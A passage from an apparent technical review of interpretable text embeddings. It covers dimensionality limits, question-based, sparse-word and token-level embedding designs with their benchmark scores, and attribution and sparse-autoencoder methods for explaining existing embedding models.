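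Weller and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions also limits which sets of documents a search can return. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there must be a query that ranks those k above all the others. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring document in the set must beat the best one outside it by at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy:

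d ≥ log(number of sets of k documents) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof compares two different sets, with document i only in the first and document j only in the second. The query for the first set must score i above j by 2γ, and the query for the second must do the reverse, so the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit. Each set needs its own ball, so the number of sets has the same limit.

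With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, a million documents need at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions.

Weller and colleagues then built a dataset called LIMIT to test the problem in ordinary language. It has 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?" Each query has exactly two correct profiles. The correct profiles all belong to the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them.

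The task is trivial for a person, but leading embedding models struggled to include even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100. Training an embedding model on similar examples hardly helped. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, was almost perfect, but it did much worse when Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms in a version with only the 46 profiles.

This is good evidence that embedding models fail at the task, but not that they fail because they have too few dimensions. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without a language model, 12 dimensions were enough to separate every pair among the 46 profiles. The models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions.

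The theory is also less discouraging if each query has only a few right documents. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, note that with k right documents per query, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a collection of any size if the gap between right and wrong documents can be arbitrarily small. LIMIT would need only five dimensions, but the standard construction guarantees a gap of only about one hundred-millionth, which a tiny change in a vector could erase. Their own main result is more useful, because it shows that the largest possible gap needs a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(n/k), which grows slowly with the number of documents, n.

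Weller's and Bangachev's teams agree on most of the mathematics and differ mainly in emphasis. A thousand dimensions are plenty for queries with a handful of right answers, but may be too few if people want arbitrary sets of hundreds. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed harder retrieval tasks in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*. Single vectors would have to be exponentially large to handle these tasks, while models that keep several vectors per text need only a moderate amount of space.

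Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* whether the number of dimensions limits retrieval on existing search tasks. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known right answers to calculate a good vector for each query. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, these query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. Trained encoders, which have to work from the query's text, rarely exceeded 50%. On LIMIT, a model with 2,560 dimensions learned its training queries perfectly but found only 7% of the right profiles for new ones.

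The 95% is a generous upper bound because no real encoder has access to the answers, and Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that other training methods might narrow the gap. Still, the document vectors evidently had enough capacity, and the difficulty was learning where to place the queries.

The limit on dimensions is therefore a weak argument against readable embeddings. It explains why a developer can't just label the axes of a short vector, but it is also a reason to use longer vectors, which have room for more named concepts. Weller and colleagues describe keyword methods like BM25 as single vectors with very many dimensions, and each dimension is a word people can read.

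### A similarity score depends on two texts

Even if the vectors were perfectly readable, knowing that a complaint is about cards, travel and fees wouldn't tell a person why it matched a particular page, because the match also depends on what the page is about. Opitz and colleagues emphasise that the two vectors are multiplied together, so methods that give each input a separate attribution aren't enough.

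If the axes have names, the dot product removes much of this difficulty. Each product xᵢyᵢ is one concept's contribution, and the products add up exactly to the score. For yes/no vectors, the score is the number of questions answered "yes" for both texts, and the list of those questions is the explanation. That list can be long, so Oda and colleagues replace groups of specific questions with more general ones for human readers.

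Cosine similarity is harder to explain because it also depends on what the texts don't share. Suppose text A is about sport and health, with vector (1, 1), and text B is about sport only, with vector (1, 0). Their cosine is 0.71. If A also discusses finance, the vectors become (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Their dot product is still 1, but their cosine falls to 0.58. A list of shared concepts couldn't explain the fall, because the texts still share only sport.

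Users of a search engine may also want to know why one page ranked above another, or why a page they expected is missing. The bank can answer by subtracting the two pages' contributions concept by concept, but the explanation then involves three texts, the question and the two pages. Interpretability by design is still possible, but the developer has to make the comparison readable as well as the vectors, and an explanation of one match may not apply when the same page matches a different question.

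### Changing the model means changing the collection

A search system usually embeds its documents in advance, stores the vectors in an index, and compares each new query with them. If the bank switches to a readable embedding model, it normally has to embed the whole collection again.

The rotation example shows why vectors from an old and a new model can't be mixed. Suppose the new model differs from the old one only by the 45-degree rotation, so the two are equally good. The old vector for text A, about sport and health, is (1, 1). The new vector for a query about health is (−0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is 0, although either model on its own would give 1.

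The computation needed to embed a collection again depends on its size and the encoder. It may be trivial for a few thousand help pages and considerable for billions of web pages. It also recurs whenever a developer adds a concept to the list, because every stored document then needs a value for that concept.

Longer vectors also take more memory, storage and search time, which is why developers often shrink them from around 3,000 dimensions to as few as 128, according to *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026). A vector of 1,024 ordinary 32-bit numbers takes about 4 kilobytes. Storing 13,914 answers in the same format would take about 56 kilobytes per document, or 56 gigabytes for a million documents.

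But developers use that format out of habit, and yes/no answers don't need it. At one bit each, the 13,914 answers take only 1.7 kilobytes, less than the dense vector (though developers can compress dense vectors too). If most answers are "no", the index can store only the "yes" answers, as keyword search engines have long stored which words each document contains. A bank whose software handles only short dense vectors would have to replace or extend it, but this practical difficulty doesn't limit what embeddings can do.

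Oda and colleagues' method also avoids most of the computation needed to embed a collection again. It uses small regression models to predict the answer to each question from an ordinary embedding model's vector, rather than from the text itself. A bank that already stores dense vectors from a suitable model could run these predictors on them, and would only have to train one more to add "seasonal work". But the method gives up interpretability by design, because an opaque network still produces the dense vector, and the predictors can't recover anything missing from it.

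## How well do embedding models built to be interpretable perform?

How much performance interpretable embedding models lose relative to dense ones depends more on their design than on interpretability itself. Embeddings made of yes/no answers come fairly close to dense ones at judging how similar two sentences are, but score more than 40% lower in search. Embeddings with one coordinate per vocabulary word now match dense models of the same size in search, although some of their coordinates have become harder to interpret.

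### How MTEB measures embeddings

Researchers usually evaluate embedding models on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection of datasets with fixed scoring rules. Three of its tasks are relevant here.

The first is semantic textual similarity (STS), which uses pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity. As Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) describe in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, MTEB's software computes the cosine for each pair of vectors and compares the cosines with the ratings by Spearman correlation, which looks only at the two rankings. Without ties, the formula is:

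ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and dᵢ is the difference between pair i's two ranks. If people rank four pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model swaps the middle two, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

For clustering, the software sorts the vectors into groups and compares the groups with known categories. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness. Homogeneity is 1 if every group contains a single category, and completeness is 1 if every category stays in a single group. If two texts are about cards and two are about loans, and the software puts each text in its own group, homogeneity is 1, completeness is 0.5, and the V-measure is 0.67.

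Retrieval scores are nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Each relevant document in the top ten adds 1/log₂(i + 1), where i is its position, and the score is this total divided by the highest possible total. If a query has one relevant document, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.5 when it comes third and 0 when it is not in the top ten.

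Researchers usually multiply all three measures by 100 and average them over several datasets. Averages from different papers are often not comparable because the choice of datasets varies. For example, Zhang and colleagues use nine STS datasets and Oda and colleagues use seven.

### Yes/no questions

A bank could describe each text by its answers to "Is it about cards?", "Is it a complaint?" and "Does it mention travel?". A complaint about a card that failed abroad becomes (1, 1, 1), and a page on card fees becomes (1, 0, 0). The cosine similarity of two texts is the number of "yes" answers they share, divided by the square root of the product of their "yes" counts. With a longer list of questions, if one text has 40 "yes" answers, the other has 90 and they share 30, the score is 30/√3,600 = 0.5.

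QA-Emb (2024) uses a large language model to generate both the questions and the answers. Opitz and colleagues report that it beat several baselines at predicting brain activity in people listening to language, a narrower task than general search. Asking a language model thousands of questions about every text is also slow and expensive.

*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) introduced CQG-MBQA to reduce this cost and to find questions that separate texts better. A language model writes the questions by contrasting clusters of texts, an approach that Oda and colleagues later made hierarchical. Small networks then learn to predict the answers from a dense embedding, so the language model answers the questions only during training.

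Oda and colleagues test every question on five texts from its own cluster and five from elsewhere. The question's score is the share of "yes" answers in its own cluster minus the share elsewhere. A question that gets "yes" for all five texts in its cluster and one of the other five scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. They keep only the higher-scoring question when two are nearly the same.

The table shows MTEB averages from their paper. AnglE and the OpenAI model are dense, and BM25 is keyword matching.

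| Model | STS | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| OpenAI | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| BM25 | – | – | 43.2 |
| QA-Emb's questions | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| CQG-MBQA, rerun | 79.3 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| Hierarchy, 13,914 questions | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Hierarchy, 3,462 questions | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| Hierarchy, 861 questions | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |

AnglE is the most useful comparison, because the dense encoder underlying Oda and colleagues' questions belongs to the AnglE family. Their model scores 7 points lower than AnglE on STS, 4 lower on clustering and 25 lower on retrieval, which is roughly the performance lost by using questions. Oda and colleagues took the dense scores from the CQG-MBQA paper, so newer dense models may be further ahead.

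The retrieval result is poor even for a readable method. BM25, whose coordinates are ordinary words, scores 12 points higher. The question-based embeddings beat BM25 on two of the six datasets, narrowly on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions (69.7 against 68.4), and more clearly on one where the task is to find the best counterargument to an argument (55.0 against 49.3). On a dataset of scientific claims, they score 25.4 and BM25 scores 68.7. This may be because many scientific abstracts have the same answers to the same questions, while a rare term such as a gene name picks out the right one.

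### How many answers must a person read?

Oda and colleagues measure the burden on the reader as the number of questions answered "yes" for both texts. Using more questions improves scores but makes explanations longer. They consider 3,462 questions the best compromise, because increasing the number to 13,914 gave readers much more to read and improved performance only a little. That fits the STS and clustering results, but the table shows that retrieval improved by more than 4 points.

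Each small network outputs a probability, and the cut-off for counting it as a "yes" also affects performance. Performance was best with a cut-off of 0.3 (the table uses 0.5), but a higher cut-off shortens the explanation. At 0.7, a set of general questions worked better than an equally large random sample of specific ones, probably because nearly all the specific ones were answered "no". General questions are therefore the better choice for a question bank of only a few hundred.

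Oda and colleagues also use the hierarchy to shorten explanations without changing the embedding. They replace each specific question with a more general one from the level above, which several specific questions often share. For most pairs of levels, an automatic check found that over two thirds of the specific questions implied their replacements, so a sizeable minority may not.

One of their examples shows the problem. A user asks what level of blood pressure is too low, and the matching passage discusses a reading of 90/60. Both texts get "yes" for being related to health or medical conditions, but the hierarchy replaces that question with "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" A text can be about health without discussing anatomy. The question about commonly accepted blood pressure thresholds gets "yes" for the passage but "no" for the query, so it doesn't count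 as something they share, even though both are about blood pressure levels.

A reader can check an answer like this against the text, which is impossible with a coordinate of a dense embedding. But the reader can't find out why the model produced that answer, because the named coordinates are computed from a dense embedding that is still opaque. QA-Emb has the same limitation, although it uses a language model instead of a dense encoder.

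### A separate vector for each aspect of meaning

S3BERT, which Juri Opitz and Anette Frank introduced in 2022, assigns meanings to blocks of an embedding rather than to individual coordinates. One block might represent negation, another quantities, and another who does what to whom. The dot product of two embeddings is the sum of the dot products of their corresponding blocks, so a reader can see which aspects make two texts similar.

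Opitz and Frank derive the training target for each block from abstract meaning representations, which are graphs of a sentence's meaning with labelled parts for things like negation and number. A graph-matching program compares the relevant parts of two sentences' graphs, and training pushes the similarity of the two negation blocks, for example, towards the program's score for negation. A further block captures whatever the chosen aspects leave out. The training objective also includes a consistency loss, which keeps the overall similarity close to that of the original dense model.

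Opitz and colleagues give the example of "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing", which have a similarity of 0.76. The matching concepts raise the score, and the differing numbers lower it.

The consistency loss gives good reason to expect S3BERT to be nearly as accurate as the original model, although it is a training goal and not a benchmark result. It also means that S3BERT tends to keep the original model's faults. Opitz and colleagues cite a study in which most retrieval models did no better than chance at ranking documents that differed only by a negation. If S3BERT starts from such a model, the negation block may show that "my card was charged" and "my card was not charged" disagree, while the overall similarity score stays high. This would help diagnose the fault, but it wouldn't fix the search.

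The blocks also give only the similarity between texts on each aspect. Rotating all the vectors in a block together leaves every similarity unchanged, so its individual coordinates still have no fixed meaning. A bank could learn that two complaints differ in their quantities, but not what quantity either one mentions. And someone has to choose the aspects in advance and find a way to measure each one.

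### Mixtures of senses

*iBERT* (Anand, Alshomary and McKeown, 2025) applies the idea behind Backpack models to embeddings. Each token has eight fixed sense vectors, and a transformer computes how much of each to use in a given text. The text's embedding is an average of these mixtures. In the best versions, this average gives more weight to senses that are strongly active in the text.

iBERT was not tested on MTEB. Anand and colleagues evaluated it on writing style and authorship, against an ordinary encoder that they trained on the same data. These are the results for one of the best versions, with inputs of up to 512 tokens and training on pairs of texts that differ in style:

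| Test | iBERT | Ordinary encoder |
|---|---|---|
| STEL (recognising styles) | 38.2 | 30.6 |
| Style-or-Content (separating style from content) | 92.0 | 91.7 |
| PAN (same author or not; guessing gives 50) | 59.4 | 63.5 |

iBERT gains substantially on STEL but loses 4 points on PAN, so Anand and colleagues' conclusion that it is interpretable "without compromising performance" is too broad. It is also the larger model, with 171.4 million parameters against 149.7 million. After general pretraining, it predicted masked words less well. Its loss was 1.29 compared with 1.09, so it gave the right word a probability about 18% lower on average (as a geometric mean). Part of this gap may arise because both models began with weights from an ordinary encoder, which suit the ordinary design better.

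The training labels also matter. When Anand and colleagues trained only on pairs labelled by author, iBERT scored about 7% on Style-or-Content and the ordinary encoder scored 29%. They suggest that the ordinary encoder benefited from using topic as a stand-in for style. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the test, which sets style against content, so relying on topic should lower the score.

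The evidence that the senses are meaningful is mixed. Removing one sense reduced the distance between texts with and without spelling and capitalisation errors by 66% and hardly affected other styles, which is good evidence that the embedding relies on this sense for those errors. But a classifier could recognise all-lower-case text from any one of the eight senses with at least 76% accuracy, and the highest accuracy (98%) came from a sense other than the one removed. Much of the information is therefore present in several senses.

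Eight senses are also too few to describe what a text is about, and a similarity score doesn't split into one term per sense. Each embedding is a sum of eight parts, so the dot product of two embeddings has 64 terms, and 56 of them compare different senses. The study reports no results on STS or retrieval, so it doesn't show whether iBERT would be a good general embedding model.

### One coordinate per word

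Keyword search already has readable vectors, with one coordinate per word, but it misses synonyms. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) describes SPLADE, introduced in 2021, as an attempt to combine these readable vectors with neural training. SPLADE reuses the part of a language model that predicts masked words. At every position i of a text, this part gives each vocabulary entry j a logit Lᵢⱼ. The weight of entry j in the embedding is:

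wⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + ReLU(Lᵢⱼ))

ReLU removes negative logits, so most entries get a weight of zero. The logarithm stops a few entries from dominating. A logit of 3 gives a weight of 1.39, and a logit of 30 gives only 3.43. Each weight comes from a single position in the text because the model takes the maximum over positions. Training combines a contrastive loss with a penalty on active entries.

Suppose a customer types "card declined abroad" and the right page has the title "Payment refused in Spain". The two share no words, so BM25 would give this match a score of zero. SPLADE can add related words to both vectors. With invented weights, the match might look like this:

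| Entry | Query | Page | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| card | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| payment | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| declined | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| refused | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| abroad | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.52 |

The products add up to 4.01, and the table fully explains the score, but it doesn't show how the transformer computed 0.7 for "card".

SPLADE models fell behind for several years because they are hard to train. *Latent Terms* (2026) notes that good results take much more than adding a word-prediction layer to an encoder. *SPARSEUP* (Formal, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change a language model's predictions, so pretraining leaves the logits' overall level arbitrary. ReLU depends on that level, and if most logits are positive, nearly every word is active at the start of training.

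The SPARSEUP model has three remedies. It subtracts a constant from the logits so that only about one in a thousand starts out positive. It lets each position activate at most 12 vocabulary entries. It also merges variants such as "paris" and "Paris", which reduces the vocabulary from about 50,000 entries to 34,000.

### Does a readable search model still lose accuracy?

Formal and colleagues compare four types of model. The comparison is unusually fair because the models use the same underlying encoder, have fewer than 150 million parameters each, and were trained on closely comparable data. Scores are nDCG@10 averaged over 13 datasets from BEIR, a standard retrieval benchmark.

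| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DenseOn | dense | 57.9 |
| SPARSEUP, same training stages and data | one coordinate per word | 58.1 |
| SPARSEUP-v2, full recipe | one coordinate per word | 59.2 |
| SlideOn | sparse autoencoder entries | 58.7 |
| LateOn | one vector per token | 58.9 |

The fairest comparison is 58.1 against 57.9, effectively a tie. SPARSEUP-v2's higher score comes partly from extra data and from imitating a stronger model during training. Formal helped create SPLADE, so an independent replication would be useful. But this is the strongest evidence so far that an embedding can be readable without losing search accuracy.

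SPARSEUP-v2 also beat DenseOn on 10 of 13 wider benchmarks, including finance (66.7 against 59.8), but did worse on chemistry (72.5 against 76.4). On LIMIT, which uses queries such as "who likes X?", SPARSEUP-v2 placed 74% of the right profiles in its top 100, compared with 7% for DenseOn. This fits the view that the shortness of dense vectors is a reason to use long, readable ones instead.

On the five BEIR datasets that Oda and colleagues also report, SPARSEUP-v2 averages 48.3, about twice the 24.0 of their 13,914-question embedding. Both embeddings are sparse, and both split a score exactly into named parts. SPARSEUP probably scores higher because it uses graded weights instead of yes/no answers and because its training directly rewards good search results. The question predictors are trained only to give the right answers, whether or not those answers help find a document.

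The evidence comes from search tasks and relatively small models. *LACONIC* (2026) introduces a sparse model with a billion parameters that scores 58.7 on the same 13 datasets, so a larger model is not necessarily better. These results don't show how well word-based embeddings do on semantic textual similarity (STS) or clustering.

### Do the words keep their meaning?

Training on search results rewards useful weights, whether or not they make sense to a person. In an example from Formal and colleagues, the word fragment "cle" activates "cre", "ce", "Cole" and "cane". Researchers call such entries "wacky weights". They are more common in queries, which provide less context, and limiting each position to 12 entries only partly prevents them.

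Formal and colleagues say that SPARSEUP's vectors look less clean than those of SPLADE-v3, an older model that scores only 51.7 on BEIR. SPARSEUP therefore performs at least as well as a dense model but is somewhat less readable than SPLADE-v3. This resembles concept leakage in classifiers, where a coordinate carries information that its name doesn't describe.

*The Role of Vocabularies in Learning Sparse Representations for Ranking* (2025) reports that a larger vocabulary whose entries started with random weights retrieved better than SPLADE's ordinary vocabulary. The names of the entries can't explain this result. The paper conjectures that training gradually turns even real words into a private code for ranking. But starting from a pretrained vocabulary improved retrieval further, so the original meanings are evidently still useful.

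Users can address this by treating the words as labels that need checking. If "cane" contributes to a match between a question and a page that are both about bicycles, the explanation still correctly describes the arithmetic, but it contains no information about canes.

Some newer models use the entries of a sparse autoencoder instead of words. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) does this with SPLADE, and SlideOn is another example. These entries don't depend on how a tokenizer splits words, which matters because Formal and colleagues name multilingual and image search as weak points of word-based models. But the entries have no names, so someone has to label them and test the labels. SlideOn also scored slightly lower than SPARSEUP-v2 on BEIR and did worse on 11 of the 13 wider benchmarks, so using words doesn't seem to be a disadvantage in English text search.

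### Matching token by token

ColBERT, from 2020, doesn't compress a text into one vector. It keeps a vector for every token, finds the best match in the document for each token of the query, and adds up the results:

sim(x, y) = Σₜ maxᵤ (qₜ · dᵤ)

Here qₜ is the vector of query token t and dᵤ is the vector of document token u. Suppose the query is "card declined" and the document is "payment was refused", with these invented dot products:

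| | payment | was | refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| card | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| declined | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The best matches are "payment" for "card" and "refused" for "declined", so the score is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. A search engine can show these pairs to the user without further computation.

LateOn, which works this way, scored a point higher than DenseOn on BEIR. Its advantage was much larger on long documents (71.6 against 41.7) and on LIMIT, where it put 96% of the right profiles in its top 100. But keeping a vector for every token takes more computation. Formal and colleagues estimate that SPARSEUP-v2 matches LateOn's accuracy with about a tenth of the computation.

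Opitz and colleagues warn that the pairs are not quite an explanation in terms of words. By the last layer, each token's vector also contains information from the rest of the text. In "your card was not declined", the vector at "declined" probably reflects the word "not". If it matches "declined" in a query, the display will link the two words, although "card" or "not" may have had a large effect on the strength of the match. The alignment accurately shows which vectors matched, but not which words caused them to match. The same caution applies to SPLADE when a reader traces a weight back to one position.

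### The designs side by side

The scores below come from different tests, so each one is comparable only with the dense score in its own row.

| Design | Score | Dense comparison | Retraining needed | What is readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (13,914) | STS 79.3, clustering 38.0, retrieval 31.6 | AnglE: 85.9, 42.1, 56.2 | A small predictor per question, but no new encoder | Every coordinate and its share of the score |
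| S3BERT | Trained to reproduce the original model's similarities | The original model | Fine-tuning | Similarity for each chosen aspect |
| iBERT | STEL 38.2, PAN 59.4 | Ordinary encoder: 30.6, 63.5 | Pretraining and fine-tuning | The rough role of eight senses |
| SPARSEUP | BEIR 58.1 (59.2 with the full recipe) | DenseOn: 57.9 | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Weighted words, some of them misleading |
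| SlideOn | BEIR 58.7 | DenseOn: 57.9 | Yes | Active entries, once someone has labelled them |
| LateOn (ColBERT design) | BEIR 58.9 | DenseOn: 57.9 | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Which token vectors matched |

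## What can be explained in an embedding model that already exists?

A bank that has indexed its help pages with a dense embedding model can learn a fair amount about its matches without replacing the model. Attribution methods divide a similarity score among pairs of words, one from the query and one from the page. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite the stored vectors as lists of features that people can label. Both can show what a match is about, but very little about how the encoder computed the vectors.

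### Why one number per word isn't enough

SHAP and integrated gradients give each word one number, which loses information when the score compares two texts. Suppose a bank's customer searches for "card abroad" and a page is titled "Payments in Spain". In a sensible model, "card" matches "payments" and "abroad" matches "Spain", and each match adds 1 to the score. In a faulty model, "card" matches "Spain" and "abroad" matches "payments". SHAP gives each of these four words 1/2 in both models, because it splits the 1 from each match equally between the two matching words. To tell the models apart, the bank needs a number for every pair of words.

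### Dividing a score among pairs of words

The similarity score is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …, where each x depends only on the query and each y only on the page. An ordinary attribution method can therefore divide x₁ among the query's words and y₁ among the page's words. Multiplying a query word's share of x₁ by a page word's share of y₁ gives the pair's contribution to x₁y₁. Summing these products over all the coordinates gives the pair's contribution to the score.

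Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the query is "card declined" and the page is "payment refused", with these invented shares:

| Word | Share of coordinate 1 | Share of coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| card | 0.6 | 0 |
| declined | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| payment | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| refused | 0 | 0.7 |

The query's vector is (0.8, 0.5), the page's is (0.5, 0.8), and their score is 0.8. The pair "card" and "payment" contributes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.30 to the score. "Declined" and "refused" contribute 0.35, "declined" and "payment" contribute 0.15, and "card" and "refused" contribute 0. The four contributions add up to the score.

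Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, calculate the shares by extending integrated gradients. (A Siamese encoder is a single network that processes both texts.) Their method uses the Jacobian, a table of the slopes of every embedding coordinate with respect to every input number. It averages the Jacobian over points on a straight line from an uninformative reference text r to the real text. If f is the similarity of texts a and b, and Jₐ and J_b are the averaged, or integrated, Jacobians, then:

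f(a, b) − f(a, r) − f(r, b) + f(r, r) = Σᵢⱼ (a − r)ᵢ (JₐᵀJ_b)ᵢⱼ (b − r)ⱼ

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, so i and j run over all the numbers in the two texts. Adding up the terms for each pair of tokens gives the table.

The right-hand side equals the score f(a, b) only if the three terms containing the reference are zero, which they normally aren't. In the exact version of the method, Möller and colleagues subtract the reference's vector from every embedding, which moves the reference to zero. They also replace the cosine with a dot product, because a vector of length zero has no direction. These changes alter the similarities, so the model needs fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model reached a Spearman correlation of 85.9 with human similarity ratings, compared with 87.6 for its ordinary counterpart. A model that started from plain RoBERTa lost more, falling from 86.1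 to 77.7.

The exact version therefore explains a slightly different model from the one the bank is using. A later approximate version explains the unmodified model, and Opitz and colleagues, who include Möller, report that its results correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. But with the approximate version, the bank cannot measure the error by checking whether the contributions add up to the score.

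BiLRP calculates the shares by working backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's importance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron receives 2 from one input and 1 from another, they get two thirds and one third of its importance. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP, and Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, adapted it to text encoders. Their version treats the attention weights as constants, so, like the attribution graphs for language models, it can't explain why the encoder attended to one word and not another.

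Both methods take a lot of computation because they need a separate backward pass through the network for every coordinate of both vectors. With D dimensions, that is 2 × D passes, or 2,048 if D is 1,024. Integrated Jacobians also need the slopes at every point along the line. Both methods also use a lot of memory. If a text has 200 tokens and each token enters the network as 1,024 numbers, its Jacobian has about 210 million entries, which take up 0.8 gigabytes in the usual format. A bank could do this when investigating a complaint, but probably not for every search.

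### How reliable are the tables?

Vasileiou and Eberle tested BiLRP on a model they had trained to count the nouns two sentences share. The table for this model should highlight pairs of identical nouns. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with that pattern, BiLRP scored 0.81, a simple comparison of the token vectors 0.67, and a method based on second derivatives 0.62. The test assumes that the model counts by matching nouns, which is plausible because its counts for new sentences correlated at 0.89 with the true ones.

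They also ran a test on ordinary similarity models, rebuilding each sentence by adding its words in order of importance and measuring how quickly its embedding approached the original's. BiLRP's order worked best. This is good evidence that BiLRP finds the important words, but the test doesn't check the pairs, because the researchers first added up each word's contributions over all its pairs.

With integrated Jacobians, the result depends on the layer at which the attribution stops. When Möller and colleagues attributed their best model's score to token vectors at layer nine, they needed 50 points along the line to get within about 0.005 of the score. At layer seven they needed 1,000 points, and for the earliest layers the error had not settled after 2,500. But a table for layer nine has the same weakness as ColBERT's matches, because each token's vector already contains information from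 its neighbours.

Möller and colleagues call their attributions "provably correct" because they add up to the score. But many different tables of attributions have the same total, so the total can't show that a particular table is right. Opitz and colleagues accept that no method in this area is guaranteed to be faithful, and recommend treating each as a separate piece of evidence.

The tables are also hard to shorten. In Möller and colleagues' tests, the 5% of pairs with the largest contributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. To bring it below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of the pairs. If the bank shows a customer only the three strongest pairs, the omitted pairs may largely cancel them out.

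### Weak handling of negation

Several studies suggest that text similarity models are not sensitive enough to negation. The most direct evidence is the ranking experiment in which most search models did no better than chance. Opitz and colleagues also cite a study by Nikolaev and Padó, who compared sentences with controlled vocabulary and grammar and found that similarity scores depended more on whether two sentences mentioned the same participants than on whether they had the same predicate. Such a model might give "the bank refunded the customer" and "the bank sued the customer" a fairly high similarity score.

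Attribution gives this some support. Möller and colleagues found that their best model focused mainly on nouns and verbs, and "not" is neither. But they also show two cases where the model handled negative wording sensibly. In one, it linked "not … good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. In the second, "poorly" lowered the similarity. So these models can represent negation, but not reliably. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better.

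### Turning a stored vector into features

A table of word pairs can't show that a question and a page share a topic, such as the cost of living in the 1960s, if that topic is spread over many words. A sparse autoencoder can represent such a topic as a single feature, and researchers can train one on the encoder's embeddings without changing the encoder.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, were among the first to apply sparse autoencoders to text embeddings. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to embed 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, and their autoencoders had dictionaries of 3,072 to 9,216 entries.

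Later work has concentrated on search. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) studies web search, and *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) studies medical search. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) aims to find features that an ordinary SAE misses. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses features to change search results. *Latent Terms* applies SAEs to the encoder's token vectors before pooling.

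| Study | Main encoder | Training texts | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | SimLM | 8.8 million web passages and 0.5 million queries | 32 entries per embedding dimension, 32 to 128 active |
| *Latent Terms* | Contriever, Nomic and GTE-ModernColBERT | Educational web pages | 32,768 entries, 16 active per token |
| Shin and Kim | E5-large | 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences | 12,288 entries, 32 active |
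| Cai and colleagues | E5-large | 84,860 documents from StackExchange, with queries and generated texts | 256 active entries |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | BGE-large | 244,600 medical texts and 1,400 questions | 3,072 entries, 64 active |

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar-sounding method to build a new, readable embedding. It describes texts using the SAE features of a large language model that reads them. This doesn't explain an embedding model that the bank already has.

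### What the rewriting loses

If an SAE captured everything in a vector, search would work equally well with the rebuilt vectors. Park and colleagues tested this using the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the first correct passage is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place. SimLM's original vectors scored 0.411. The rebuilt vectors scored 0.371 with 128 active entries and 0.328 with 32. The share of correct passages that appeared in the top 1,000 fell only from 98.6% to 98.0% with 128 active entries and 96.4% with 32. The SAE seems to preserve what a passage is broadly about but lose some of the detail needed to rank the best passage first.

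However, the entries were easier to interpret when fewer were active. Park and colleagues gave a language model nine passages that strongly activated an entry and one that didn't activate it. The model picked out the odd one 86% of the time with 32 active entries and 76% of the time with 128, compared with 10% for guessing. The bank would therefore have to choose between a clearer explanation and a more complete one.

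Shin and Kim report that their SAE captures 93% of the variation in E5-large's vectors, but they give no search benchmark. Park and colleagues' best SAE captured about 89%, and the ranking score still fell by a tenth, so capturing most of the variation doesn't guarantee that search results stay the same.

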